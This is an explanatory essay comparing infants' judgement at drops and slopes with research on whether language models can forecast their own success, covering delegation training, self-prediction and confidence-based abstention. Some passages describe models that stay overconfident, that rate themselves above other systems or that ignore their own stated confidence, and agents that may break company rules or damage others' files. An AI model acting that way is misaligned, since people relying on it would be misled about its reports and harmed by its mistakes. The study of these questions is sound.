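One proposed mechanism, which Adolph describes and disputes, is that a mismatch between the senses makes infants wary at edges. An infant crawling with its face near the floor gets used to how the floor's texture moves across its view as its body tips. At an edge, the visible ground is much farther away, so it moves differently. Infants could also learn to be wary from near-falls and anxious parents. None of this knowledge is about the infant's own ability, so all of it could remain useful after a change of posture.

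Physiological evidence supports the idea. When experimenters lowered infants onto the deep side of the visual cliff, heart rates rose in infants who could crawl but not in those who couldn't yet. The infants weren't choosing whether to cross, so the difference is hard to explain purely as a judgement about their own ability.

Witherington, Campos and colleagues (2005) compared crawlers and new walkers on a visual cliff with an apparent drop of 130 cm. All the infants were 12 months old, as in the 2008 slope experiment. The new walkers avoided the deep side more consistently than the experienced crawlers did, the reverse of what happened on slopes.

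The glass makes that result hard to interpret, but *The Effect of Specific Locomotor Experiences on Infants’ Avoidance Behaviour* (Burnay, Cordovil and colleagues, 2020) reports signs of transfer without glass. The platform had a sheer 75 cm drop at one end and a tub of water, level with the platform, at the other. Each infant wore a climbing harness on a slack rope that stopped a fall after 5 cm. Each infant faced each edge once, while the experimenter stayed at least half a metre from the platform.

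Researchers tested 58 crawlers and 44 walkers. On the dry drop, 31% of the crawlers and 36% of the walkers fell, a difference that could easily be chance. Walkers who fell had been walking for 1.86 months on average, the same as walkers who didn't. If infants have to relearn about edges when they start walking, the walkers who avoided the drop should have had more practice.

The evidence that crawling experience made walkers more likely to avoid the drop is weaker. With age held constant, each extra month of crawling was associated with 1.46 times the odds of avoiding the dry drop, but the 95% interval ran from 0.87 to 2.42, which includes no effect. On the water side, months of crawling alone didn't reliably predict what walkers did.

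Burnay and colleagues also stopped counting crawling experience when an infant began to walk. Among walkers of the same age, those with more crawling experience must therefore have started crawling earlier or walking later, and such infants may be more cautious for other reasons.

Following the same infants over time avoids this problem. In *Experienced crawlers avoid real and water drop-offs, even when they are walking*, Burnay, Cordovil and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of apparatus to test 25 infants when they were experienced crawlers, again after about three weeks of walking, and again after nearly five months. The infants avoided both edges as crawlers, and their behaviour didn't differ reliably at either later test.

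This is the best evidence for transfer. At the second test, these infants had been walking for less time than the new walkers in Karasik and colleagues' experiment, who had walked for six weeks on average and often stepped off a 90 cm drop. With only 25 infants, the study could have missed a modest rise in falls. But it would probably have detected a change as large as the one in Kretch and Adolph's experiment, where none of the experienced crawlers and 63% of the new walkers went over the 90 cm edge.

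The infants might have remembered the platform from their earlier visit, but Adolph's infants fell down her ramp when they began to walk, even after visiting it repeatedly as crawlers.

### Why the results differ

The experiments with sheer drops differed in several ways.

| | Witherington and colleagues | Kretch and Adolph | Burnay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest drop | 130 cm, under glass | 90 cm | 75 cm |
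| Protection | Glass | Experimenter beside the infant | Harness |
| Before the large drop | No practice crossings | Series of smaller drops | Play on the platform |
| New walkers | More cautious than crawlers | Much less cautious than crawlers | About as cautious as when they crawled |

Height can't be the main reason infants avoid some drops and slopes but not others. Adolph and colleagues suggested early on that new walkers might be more cautious at a 130 cm drop than on a slope that fell only 70 cm. But Burnay's infants mostly avoided a 75 cm drop, and Kretch and Adolph's new walkers stepped over the edge of a higher one.

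Sheerness explains a little more. New walkers tried the 50-degree slope on 58% of trials, averaged over encouragement and discouragement, and the 90 cm drop on about 38%. An abrupt edge may make them somewhat more careful, although the two experiments used different infants and the drop was also higher. Perhaps crawling teaches infants to beware of edges, and a slope doesn't look enough like an edge for that wariness to carry over. That would reconcile Burnay's results with Adolph's results on slopes, but not with Kretch and Adolph's results on a cliff, which had a sheer edge.

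Scoring matters mostly for the visual cliff. Witherington and colleagues counted an infant as crossing only when all its limbs were on the glass, so an infant who stepped out and then retreated counted as avoiding the drop. Crawlers could also feel the solid glass under their hands, which may have encouraged them and would help explain why they crossed more than walking infants did. Even on glass, infants who are cautious in one posture aren't always cautious in another. In an older visual-cliff experiment, crawling infants who refused to cross on hands and knees rolled over the edge moments later in a wheeled baby walker.

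Burnay's results don't have these weaknesses. The drop had no glass over it, and any fall counted, even if the infant had only lost its balance while exploring. If anything, this scoring made the infants look less cautious than they were.

However, Burnay's walkers could sit or crawl once the trial began, and they had up to two and a half minutes at the edge. In the 2020 study, all eight walkers who lay on their bellies to explore the dry drop avoided falling. These infants may have recognised the danger while standing, which would be transfer. Or they may have got down for some other reason and then judged the drop in a posture they knew well. Burnay and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the infants recognised the danger before or after they got down.

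The incentives also differed, but encouragement at the moment of decision can't explain the disagreement. In Burnay's study, mothers waved toys and encouraged their infants, and most infants still stayed on the platform. In Karasik's, mothers told new walkers to stop, with no toys in sight, and some still stepped off the 90 cm drop.

The practice beforehand might explain the difference between the two studies. Before the test trials, Karasik's infants had an average of 44 trials on smaller drops, with toys and snacks to encourage them to go down and an adult to catch them when they fell. Burnay's infants met a large drop without any of this. Wariness carried over from crawling could be enough to stop a new walker at an unfamiliar edge, but could fade after dozens of trials that encourage stepping off. Experienced infants had the same practice and still refused the larger drops, so they must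 have had something more than this wariness, probably an accurate sense of their ability in that posture.

A single large drop can't test for that sense, because it is too big for every infant. An infant who avoids all big drops will pass without knowing whether their own limit is 5 cm or 25 cm. Burnay and colleagues suggest that new walkers only need to recalibrate rather than start again, as an athlete adjusts to new conditions, and that long experience of crawling speeds this up. Crawling experience didn't seem to speed up learning on Adolph's slopes, where infants took as long to learn to judge slopes when walking as they had when crawling. Experienced walkers, by contrast, adjusted to a lead-weighted pack within a session.

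Researchers could test the practice explanation by giving new walkers one trial at the large drop in Burnay's harness before taking them through the series of smaller drops. If the infants avoid the large drop the first time and step off it afterwards, both groups' results hold for the infants they tested. If they step off it both times, practice doesn't explain why the two sets of experiments differ.

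## Whether an AI forecast follows the model's own ability

A language model can forecast higher chances of success on the tasks it goes on to pass than on those it fails without knowing anything about itself, if it can tell which tasks are hard for language models in general. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of similar size. On average, a pair of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems.

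Suppose a model answers half of a set of questions correctly, and its forecast for each question is simply whether another model got it right. If the two agree on 80% of its successes and 80% of its failures, its AUROC is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + 0.8 - 0.2) = 0.80$$

Every model scored well below this before starting work on SWE-bench Pro, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra scored 0.71 on the open conjectures. Scores on different tasks aren't strictly comparable, but a fairly high AUROC doesn't prove that a model knows its own ability.

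Researchers can test for self-knowledge by changing what a model can do and then asking for new forecasts, much as Adolph and Avolio weighed toddlers down with lead. If the model's forecasts reflect only the difficulty of the task, they will stay the same. Researchers can also have a second model forecast the first model's results. If the second model does just as well, the first model's forecasts don't depend on information that only the first model has. Hathidara found that agents are better at recognising hard household tasks than at foreseeing a bad attempt. This doesn't show whether an agent's forecasts follow its own ability, because those tasks may be hard for every agent.

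### Learning when to delegate

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before answering a question, whether to solve it themselves or delegate it to a stronger model. Prompting alone didn't work well, because every model they prompted, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, chose to solve more maths questions than it answered correctly.

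The researchers trained six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The maths questions ranged from school exercises to problems from the AIME, a hard American competition, and the science questions were multiple choice. Each model attempted each training question five times. A maths question counted as solvable if at least one attempt was correct, and a science question if at least three were, because multiple-choice answers are easier to guess.

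The maths rule is generous. If a model has a chance $p$ of success on each attempt, a question counts as solvable with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^5$$

which is 67% when $p$ is only 20%. A correct decision to solve a maths question therefore doesn't mean that a single attempt will probably succeed.

In the simplest training method, the model learned to output only the label, "solve" or "delegate". In two other methods, it learned to write an explanation before the label, using explanations from itself or from a much larger model. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own explanation and choice, then earned 1 point if the choice matched the label and lost 1 if it didn't.

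Reinforcement learning compares 16 replies to the same question, so it can't teach a model whether to attempt the question when all 16 make the same choice. The Qwen3 models initially chose to solve almost every question, so Yang and colleagues started their training on questions that a model attempted in some replies but not in others. Without that step, the 8-billion-parameter model still attempted 484 of the 490 maths test questions.

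Training a model to assess itself can change what it is able to solve, so the old labels may no longer describe it. Yang and colleagues had each trained model attempt every test question five more times, and compared its choices with these new results. They scored the choices with macro F1. For each of the two choices, F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of questions given that choice that deserved it, and $R$ is the share of questions deserving it that got it. Macro F1 is the average of the two. A perfect model scores 1, while choosing "solve" every time would have scored 0.43 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths.

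The table shows the maths results. "Ability kept" is the model's accuracy after training as a percentage of its accuracy before.

| Model | Choices, untrained | Choices, bare labels | Ability kept, bare labels | Choices, reinforcement learning | Ability kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.40 | 10.5% | 0.80 | 98.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 13.3% | 0.80 | 100.7% |
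| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.76 | 89.2% | 0.77 | 101.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 84.3% | 0.75 | 100.9% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.30 | 2.1% | 0.89 | 101.9% |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 | 0.28 | 3.0% | 0.89 | 100.8% |

Training on labels alone left four of the six models almost unable to do maths and cut all six models' accuracy on science by more than half. A likely reason is that a model trained to give one-word replies to such questions stops working through them, since the models trained to write explanations kept 83% to 91% of their ability on average.

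Supervised training also used a learning rate ten times higher than reinforcement learning, which could explain some of the damage. Yang and colleagues checked this on the two smallest Qwen3 models, using supervised training with explanations. When they allowed a lower learning rate, Qwen3-4B kept 97% of its maths ability but Qwen3-1.7B kept only 72%. Three methods meant to protect ability, such as mixing in ordinary maths practice, preserved 91% to 100% of it. With those methods, the models' choices on maths scored between 0.62 and 0.75, compared with 0.84 and 0.85 for reinforcement learning in the same comparison. Reinforcement learning therefore has an advantage beyond preserving ability.

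The results on science questions were weaker. After reinforcement learning, the six models scored between 0.57 and 0.69, and the 14-billion-parameter model did slightly better with explanations. Qwen3-4B scored 0.64 when asked beforehand, while a method that sampled five answers and checked how often they agreed scored 0.75 but took much more computing.

### Choices that fit an ability the model has lost

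During three rounds of training on bare science labels, Qwen3-4B's choices increasingly matched its original labels. But its accuracy collapsed after the first round, so those choices matched its current ability less and less. A toddler wearing a lead-weighted pack would make a similar mistake by still walking down every slope that was safe without it.

The training rewarded the model for reproducing the old labels, so this isn't quite a fair test of self-knowledge. But it does show that a model can lose most of an ability without adjusting its choices. A researcher who scored those choices against the original labels would have concluded that the model's self-assessment was improving.

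With reinforcement learning, the choices fitted the old and new abilities equally well, but the two abilities were almost the same. Across eight combinations of model, training subject and test subject, 4.5% of the questions changed from solvable to unsolvable or the reverse. Testing an unchanged model twice would have reclassified about 5.4% of them, because five attempts give a noisy result. So reinforcement learning taught these models to make choices that fit a stable ability, but this result doesn't show whether the choices would change to match if something else changed that ability.

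### Transfer to other subjects

A model could score well on the maths test by recognising which exam a question came from and delegating the AIME questions. To measure this, Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's choices among questions from the same source. For Qwen3-4B, choosing at random scored about 0.47, the shuffled choices 0.70 and the real ones 0.80. Roughly 70% of the model's improvement over chance therefore came from how often it attempted questions from each source, and the rest from picking the right questions within a source. All six models beat their shuffled scores by 3 to 10 percentage points.

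Training on science carried over well to maths, where the two smallest Qwen3 models scored 0.79 and 0.78. Training on maths carried over less well to science, where the smaller of the two scored 0.63 and the larger scored 0.51, about chance level.

Yang and colleagues also tested these models on 722 Python problems without further training. The untrained models delegated at most two problems. After training on maths, Qwen3-1.7B delegated 124. It could solve 15% of those and 67% of the ones it kept. Its macro F1 rose from 0.36 to 0.64. The larger model's score rose most after training on science, from 0.41 to 0.63. Neither model lost any coding ability.

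Choosing which questions to delegate can improve accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B got 60% of 490 maths questions right on its own. When it chose 96 of them to delegate to a much larger model, the combined accuracy was 73%, compared with 65% when the 96 were picked at random. But predicting its own failures isn't enough for a model to predict whether delegation will help, because the larger model may fail on the same questions. In a separate science test, the small model failed on 49% of questions, and the larger model could correctly answer only some of those, about 30% of all questions.

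### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

None of the transfer results show that the model bases its choices on its own ability. On a new set of olympiad problems, Qwen3-4B attempted 91% of the easiest and 6% of the hardest, but a model that judged only the difficulty of the problems would do the same.

Yang and colleagues therefore compared the Qwen3 models with OLMoE, a small model from another laboratory. They had each model attempt the 722 coding problems 32 times, and checked whose success rates the Qwen3 choices followed. They used partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities $a$ and $b$ move together once the part explained by a third, $c$, has been removed:

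$$r_{ab\mid c} = \frac{r_{ab} - r_{ac}\,r_{bc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ac}^2)(1-r_{bc}^2)}}$$

The choices had partial correlations of 0.22 to 0.32 with the Qwen3 model's own success, controlling for OLMoE's success, but only 0.04 to 0.09 with OLMoE's success, controlling for the Qwen3 model's. Yang and colleagues conclude that the choices track the model's own ability.

A model with no self-knowledge could produce nearly the same correlations. Suppose its choices depend only on how easy a problem is for language models in general, plus some noise. Suppose also that this easiness correlates at 0.4 with the choices, 0.9 with Qwen3's success and 0.6 with OLMoE's, and that nothing else connects the three. The choices then correlate at 0.36 with Qwen3's success and 0.24 with OLMoE's. The two models' success rates correlate at 0.54, close to the 0.53 that Yang and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B. The resulting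 partial correlations are 0.28 with Qwen3 and 0.06 with OLMoE, almost exactly the published pattern.

OLMoE is a single, weak model, so its results are an imperfect measure of general difficulty, and controlling for its success leaves much of that difficulty in the data. The same problem affects another comparison, in which the choices scored 0.05 to 0.06 higher than a rule that delegated the problems OLMoE solved least often. The average success of many models, or the success of one with similar overall ability, would be a harder baseline to beat.

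Yang and colleagues also paired choices trained for one Qwen3 model with the abilities of another. The choices trained for the 8-billion-parameter model would make the 1.7-billion-parameter model's attempt rate on maths questions 11 percentage points higher than the share it could solve. With the small model's own choices, the two rates were almost equal. This shows that training can fit the overall attempt rate to a particular model, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model can identify which questions it can solve.

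### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared a model with an outsider more directly. They asked models about their own hypothetical answers, such as what the second character of a reply would be or whether the reply would be an even number. They trained each model on tens of thousands of correct answers about its own behaviour, then trained a different model on the same kind of data about the first.

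Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time on new tasks, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

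In one experiment, researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it about the change. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This is some of the best evidence that a model's predictions about itself can follow a change nobody has described to it.

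Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then reports the property it was asked to predict. If so, its predictions would change automatically whenever its answers did. This would also explain why the models couldn't predict the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character, since they can't compose a whole story internally before writing it. An agent likewise can't work through a long software repair internally before starting it.

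Predicting success is also a different problem from predicting an answer. A model can predict that it will answer "B" without being able to predict whether "B" is correct. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models have an advantage in predicting their own behavior and attributes it to their access to their own learned abstractions, but doesn't treat such results as evidence that they are aware of how they process information.

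### Forecasts by outsiders

Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, tested 15 models without training them first. The models had to predict which words they would associate with a target word, whether they would refuse a request, and which of four exam questions they would find harder. Guessing would score 50%. The best model scored 63% on word associations. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 32% on refusals, despite strong results on other benchmarks.

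On question difficulty, the larger models scored around 70% and the smaller ones around 60%. Models that reason at length did no better than their counterparts that don't, at 68.3% and 68.7%. But the test depends mostly on answer length. When a model got both questions in a pair right, or both wrong, the question that took it more text counted as harder. The two groups of models answered 88% and 80% of the questions correctly, so if their errors fell at random, length would decide about four fifths of the pairs for the first group and two thirds for the second. Ezra and colleagues also didn't check whether another model could have ranked the questions equally well.

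In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model predicts its own correctness better than another model does. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether Llama would answer exam questions correctly, without showing them its answers. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%, so Llama had no advantage in predicting itself. However, Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate. The results don't show that either model could tell Llama's successes from its failures, so they are weak evidence about self-knowledge.

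Ashuach and colleagues looked for self-knowledge inside the models with probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal state as input. Each probe predicted from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Across all questions, probes that used another model's state did about as well as probes that used the model's own. On factual questions where the two models' results differed, probes that used the model's own state did about 5% better. On maths questions where the results differed, they did no better.

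Choosing questions on which the models disagree favours predictions from a model's own state, because whatever the other model's state reveals about that model's success is misleading about the first model's. The 5% advantage may therefore be an overestimate, and the lack of an advantage in maths is stronger evidence because the test favoured finding one. The difference may arise because the facts a model remembers depend on its particular training, while hard maths problems are hard for most models in similar ways.

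*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. In one of its nine tests, models saw the exact questions and then predicted their own success rates in different academic subjects. These predictions correlated with the real rates at 0.43. When the models instead predicted the results of capable AI systems in general, the correlation with their own results was 0.40. The other models' actual success rates correlated much more strongly with a model's own results, at 0.83.

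They estimated how much of the variation was specific to each model with

$$1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

where $r$ is the correlation between a model's results and the average of the others, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. For success across academic subjects, the answer was about 4%. There was almost nothing model-specific to know, so a model could hardly have shown self-knowledge on this test. Other tests left far more room, such as whether an agent would break a company's rules, but there too the models' self-predictions were poor. Across all nine tests, predictions about themselves correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

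Models predicted higher success rates when asked about themselves than when asked about capable AI systems in general. Some of their overconfidence may therefore come from rating themselves above other systems, even when their ranking of tasks comes from general knowledge.

Two other comparisons had similar results. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) found that models were at most marginally better at predicting which considerations would decide their own forecasts of events than which would decide another model's. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage when trained models explained their own behaviour, though one pair of models was an exception.

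### Changing what a model can do

Very few studies change a model's ability and then ask for new forecasts of success. The command-line tests in *Blind Spots* did so almost by accident, when further training raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate by 13 points and its average forecast fell by 3. A simple measure of how far forecasts follow ability is

$$k = \frac{\text{change in average forecast}}{\text{change in success rate}}$$

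which is 1 when they move together and 0 when the forecasts ignore the change. Here it is about −0.2. One pair of models isn't much evidence, and the training may have changed how the model states its confidence as well as what it can do.

Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to make some narrow predictions, but, as Yang and colleagues also found, the training changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described what they did before it. Switching reasoning on in the three newest models changed their behaviour but left their general descriptions of it largely the same. Reasoning did improve two models' predictions when they could see the exact questions, but it improved their predictions about AI systems in general by a similar amount.

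Studies of tool use come close to testing whether a model's forecast follows its own ability. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) compared models' statements about whether they needed a calculator or search tool with their measured ability to do without one, and found a poor match. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that a probe of a small model's internal state was a better guide to when it needed a tool than the model's own answer. At about 0.76 tool calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% using the probe and 87.1% using the model's answer about whether it could do without the tool. The model's internal state may therefore contain more information about its ability than its statements do.

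Neither comparison removes a tool and measures how far the forecasts fall. *The Confidence Dichotomy* compares confidence with and without tools, but to find out which kinds of tool make confidence unreliable. A test of self-knowledge would have a model forecast its success on the same tasks with and without a tool, or with ten minutes to reason and then with one minute, and measure its actual success under each condition.

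If a model's forecasts follow its own ability, taking away its calculator should lower them most on the tasks for which that model needed it. Its forecasts should also be more accurate about which tasks those are than the forecasts of another model told about the same change. A fall in the average forecast wouldn't be enough, because any model can work out that arithmetic is harder without a calculator.

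## Where the analogy between infants and AI systems fails

Researchers infer an infant's judgement from whether it sets off down the ramp, but they usually infer a language model's judgement from a probability stated in its reply. If that probability is unrelated to what the model goes on to do, comparing the model's forecasts with infants' attempt rates means comparing statements with behaviour.

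### Whether models act on the numbers they state

In Barkan and colleagues' coding contracts, a cut-off on the stated probabilities reproduced nearly all of each model's decisions. This is weak evidence that the models used their forecasts, because some of them accepted almost every contract. If a model accepts 95% of its contracts, a cut-off below all its forecasts reproduces 95% of its decisions, even if the model ignores those forecasts. The evidence is stronger for models that declined about half the contracts, such as Claude Sonnet 3.5. But every model had to write its probability and then its decision on the same line, so it may have chosen the decision to match the number.

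Barkan and colleagues also conclude that the decisions were approximately rational, given the forecasts. Let $u(w)$ be the value to a model of having won $w$ dollars, and $p_w$ its cut-off at that point. At the cut-off, accepting and declining are equally good, so

$$p_w\,u(w+1) + (1-p_w)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

Setting $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$ then gives all the other values in turn. For every model, $u$ rose with $w$, as it should for a contractor who prefers more money. But the equation can be rearranged as

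$$u(w+1)-u(w) = \frac{1-p_w}{p_w}\,\big[u(w)-u(w-1)\big]$$

Any cut-off between 0 and 100% makes the fraction positive, so $u$ must rise regardless of the model's behavior. The finding about cut-offs is therefore the only one that could have been different.

The equation also implies that, with a constant cut-off of 80%, each dollar is worth a quarter of the one before. A model with those values would turn down a 70% chance of winning a million dollars if it came with a 30% chance of losing one dollar. This strange result counts in favour of the other explanation for a high cut-off, that the model doesn't treat its own "80%" as an actual 80% chance.

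In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for wrong answers. A model earned 1 point for a right answer and nothing for declining, and the prompt set the penalty for a wrong answer at between 0.1 and 100 points. The confidence needed to make answering worthwhile therefore rose from 9% to 99%, but the models kept answering almost everything. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 points or more, GPT-5-mini's confidence averaged 67%, well below the cut-off of at least 91%. Its confidence justified only 26% of its decisions. Across ten models, this share ranged from 12% to 62%. Telling the models to base their decisions on their confidence made almost no difference.

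The two findings can both be right. Barkan and colleagues kept the stakes at one dollar and showed each model its failures, so a model could use the same cut-off throughout. Wang and colleagues found that models don't adjust their cut-off when the stakes change, much as the infants on bridges ignored the height of the fall.

In Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a model answered a question and rated its confidence without knowing that it would later choose whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. In four models without extended reasoning, the ratings on one of the scales separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65. They predicted the later choice better, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher. The probability the model internally assigned to its chosen option predicted correctness better than the ratings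 did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80.

A model that withheld every answer it rated below some level would also produce this gap. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that those internal probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the choice but barely predicted correctness. In one model, changing the internal activity associated with stated confidence changed the model's decisions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also finds a causal link between confidence and abstention.

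These ratings came after the answers, so they aren't forecasts. But if a model's forecasts work the same way, they are more like an infant's attempts than they first appear. They would also share the drawback of mixing an estimate of success with a readiness to go ahead.

### Children who predict more than they expect

People's predictions can also differ from their actions. Xia, Poorthuis and colleagues (2021), in *Young children's overestimation of performance*, asked 101 Chinese and 98 Dutch children aged 4 and 5 how well they would do on a motor task and a memory task. Children in both countries overestimated their performance by similar amounts, and mostly kept doing so after realistic feedback. Most children this age have been walking for about three years, which by Adolph's account is long enough to judge a ramp well.

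Poor memory doesn't seem to explain why young children overestimate their performance. *Young children's overestimation of performance* describes earlier studies in which four-year-olds could usually recall how they had just done but still overestimated how well they would do on the next task. Another explanation is wishful thinking, where children asked how many pictures they will remember give the number they would like to remember.

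Children may judge their chances more accurately than their predictions suggest. In *Overoptimistic predictions and well-calibrated expectations*, 48 preschoolers played a game of chance and 64 played a memory game. They predicted unrealistically good results, then showed surprise when they achieved them. Delight can look like surprise, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Lapidow, Killeen and Walker note in *Learning to recognize uncertainty vs. recognizing uncertainty to learn* that young children often respond to uncertainty when they explore, even though their explicit judgements are overconfident.

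A model's forecast is therefore closer to a four-year-old's spoken prediction than to a one-year-old's refusal. Both are responses to someone else's question, and both tend to stay too high after feedback. According to *Anchoring Effect of Performance Feedback on Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring*, older children and adults become underconfident with practice, while preschoolers stay overconfident over several sessions. The models in the contract experiment were also still overconfident after eight contracts. Children's surprise suggests that their expectations are more realistic than their predictions. Similarly, one small model's internal state was a better guide to when it needed a tool than its answer was.

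The evidence is mixed on whether children are more optimistic about themselves than about others. Xia and colleagues found that children overestimated their peers about as much as themselves, which suggests general optimism about the tasks. But *The development of optimistic expectations in young children* (2022) found that 152 children aged three to six, when asked about the outcomes of events, were more optimistic for themselves than for others. Language models resemble the children in that study, since they predicted higher success rates for themselves than for capable AI systems in general.

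Infants are interesting because weeks of practice correct an error and a new posture brings it back. None of these studies of preschoolers shows that pattern, so switching to preschoolers also makes the comparison less useful.

### Checking before committing

Infants can look, touch and rock at the edge of a slope before they decide. In the short coding tests, Barkan and colleagues allowed each model to reply only with a percentage, which is like asking a toddler from across the room whether it can manage a ramp. Some of the models' overconfidence may therefore come from how the researchers asked.

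A lack of information probably isn't the main cause of overconfidence, since more information helps only if the learner knows how to use it. Agents that could read a project's files first were still overconfident by at least 35 percentage points, and new crawlers often explore a slope at length before falling down it.

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured how confidence changes as a simulated robot gathers information. They tested four models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. At each step, each model assigns probabilities to possible movements and carries out the most likely one. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen movements and compared the average with whether the robot finished the task.

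The calibration of one of the models, OpenVLA, improved sharply until about halfway through its tasks, then levelled off or got worse. In one trial, the robot had to put a wine bottle on a rack. Its confidence dropped when it was 20% to 40% of the way through the task, before it touched the bottle. It later knocked the bottle over. If it had paused near the bottle to check its confidence, it could have stopped in time.

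The later decline probably happens because the probabilities describe the next movement, not the whole task. A robot that has just knocked over a bottle can still assign a high probability to its next arm movement. Researchers also calculated each trial's halfway point from its total length, which wouldn't be available to a robot during the task.

An infant can check a slope without going down it, by rocking at the edge, but a model that considers whether it can solve a maths problem can easily end up solving it. Checking and trying become distinct again when a task affects the outside world. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, describes a robot that gives a drawer a small pull, both to start opening it and to test a prediction of how it will move. A software agent could similarly try a change on a copy of a database. A fairer comparison with infants would allow such checks and record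 the agent's forecast just before the first step it can't undo.

### A growing infant and a fixed model

An infant is a single learner whose body changes gradually, while a released model usually keeps the same parameters until its developer replaces it with a different system. Comparing successive Claude models is therefore more like testing babies of different ages once each than following one baby for months.

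A model's ability should be easier to judge than an infant's because it is fixed. A correction based on a model's past results keeps working as long as the model and the kind of task stay the same, whereas an infant's past results are out of date within weeks. Uniform overconfidence is therefore harder to excuse in a model than in an infant, though it is easier for someone else to correct.

The correction stops working when the next model is released. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 3.2-fold in six months. On tasks of a length that the old model completed half the time, a model released six months later would succeed about 66% of the time, assuming a success curve as flat as the one METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone relying on the old model's record would underestimate the new model's chances by about 16 percentage points.

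This difference is smaller than it seems, however. A new walker may refuse to crawl down a slope and then try to walk down it moments later, as if what it learned while crawling no longer applied. A released model's ability can also change while its parameters stay fixed, for example when someone gives it a calculator.

### Who pays for a mistake

Most of an infant's falls are harmless, and in the laboratory an experimenter catches infants who fall. New walkers may therefore judge slopes correctly and try them all anyway, which would be reasonable when falling does so little harm. But an AI agent that wrongly expects to succeed may damage someone else's files or waste their day.

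But no infant in the 2008 study got down a slope 10 degrees beyond its borderline. Let $V$ be the value of whatever an infant learns from an attempt, and $D$ the value of the best alternative, such as sliding down. Using the earlier symbols for the gain from success and the loss from failure, trying is worthwhile when

$$pG - (1-p)L + V > D$$

When $p$ is zero, this becomes $V > L + D$. Even if a fall carries no penalty, the infant has to learn something worth more than sliding down to its parent. Infants usually tried again to cross a gap they had just fallen into, so they don't seem to have learned much about their limits. They may have learned something about balance, since a simulated robot walked best after training without a penalty for falling.

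A better defence is that setting off is a good habit in most places. Suppose a new walker can't tell safe ground from ground where it is sure to fall, and that a success scores 1, a fall scores -1 and staying put scores 0. If 95% of the places it meets at home are safe, always going scores an average of 0.90, and perfect judgement would score 0.95. If half the slopes in a laboratory are too steep, always going averages 0 and perfect judgement 0.50. The habit lowers the infant's score only slightly at home, but makes it look reckless in the laboratory. The infant's behaviour can therefore be reasonable even though its judgement is inaccurate, because always going is best only for an infant that can't tell the slopes apart.

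Some researchers have suggested that overconfidence helps older children learn by encouraging them to persist. *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children's Learning?* tested this with children aged six to eight and attributes the apparent benefit to selection bias and regression to the mean. Suppose two children usually remember six pictures out of ten, and both predict eight. In the first round, one happens to remember four and the other eight, so a researcher would call only the first child overconfident. In the next round, both will probably remember about six, so the first child seems to improve and the second seems to get worse. The Association for Psychological Science's *Inflated Confidence May Not Give Children a Learning Advantage After All* adds that children who overestimate their physical abilities may take risks that lead to injuries.

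The chance of success an AI agent should require before acting depends on whose losses count. If success is worth 1 to the user and a failed attempt wastes 0.1 in computing costs, the agent should try whenever its chance of success is above 9%. If a failure also does 4 units of damage to someone else, counting that damage raises the cut-off to 80%. An agent that forecasts an 85% chance of success when its real chance is 50% would try in both cases, but should try only in the first.

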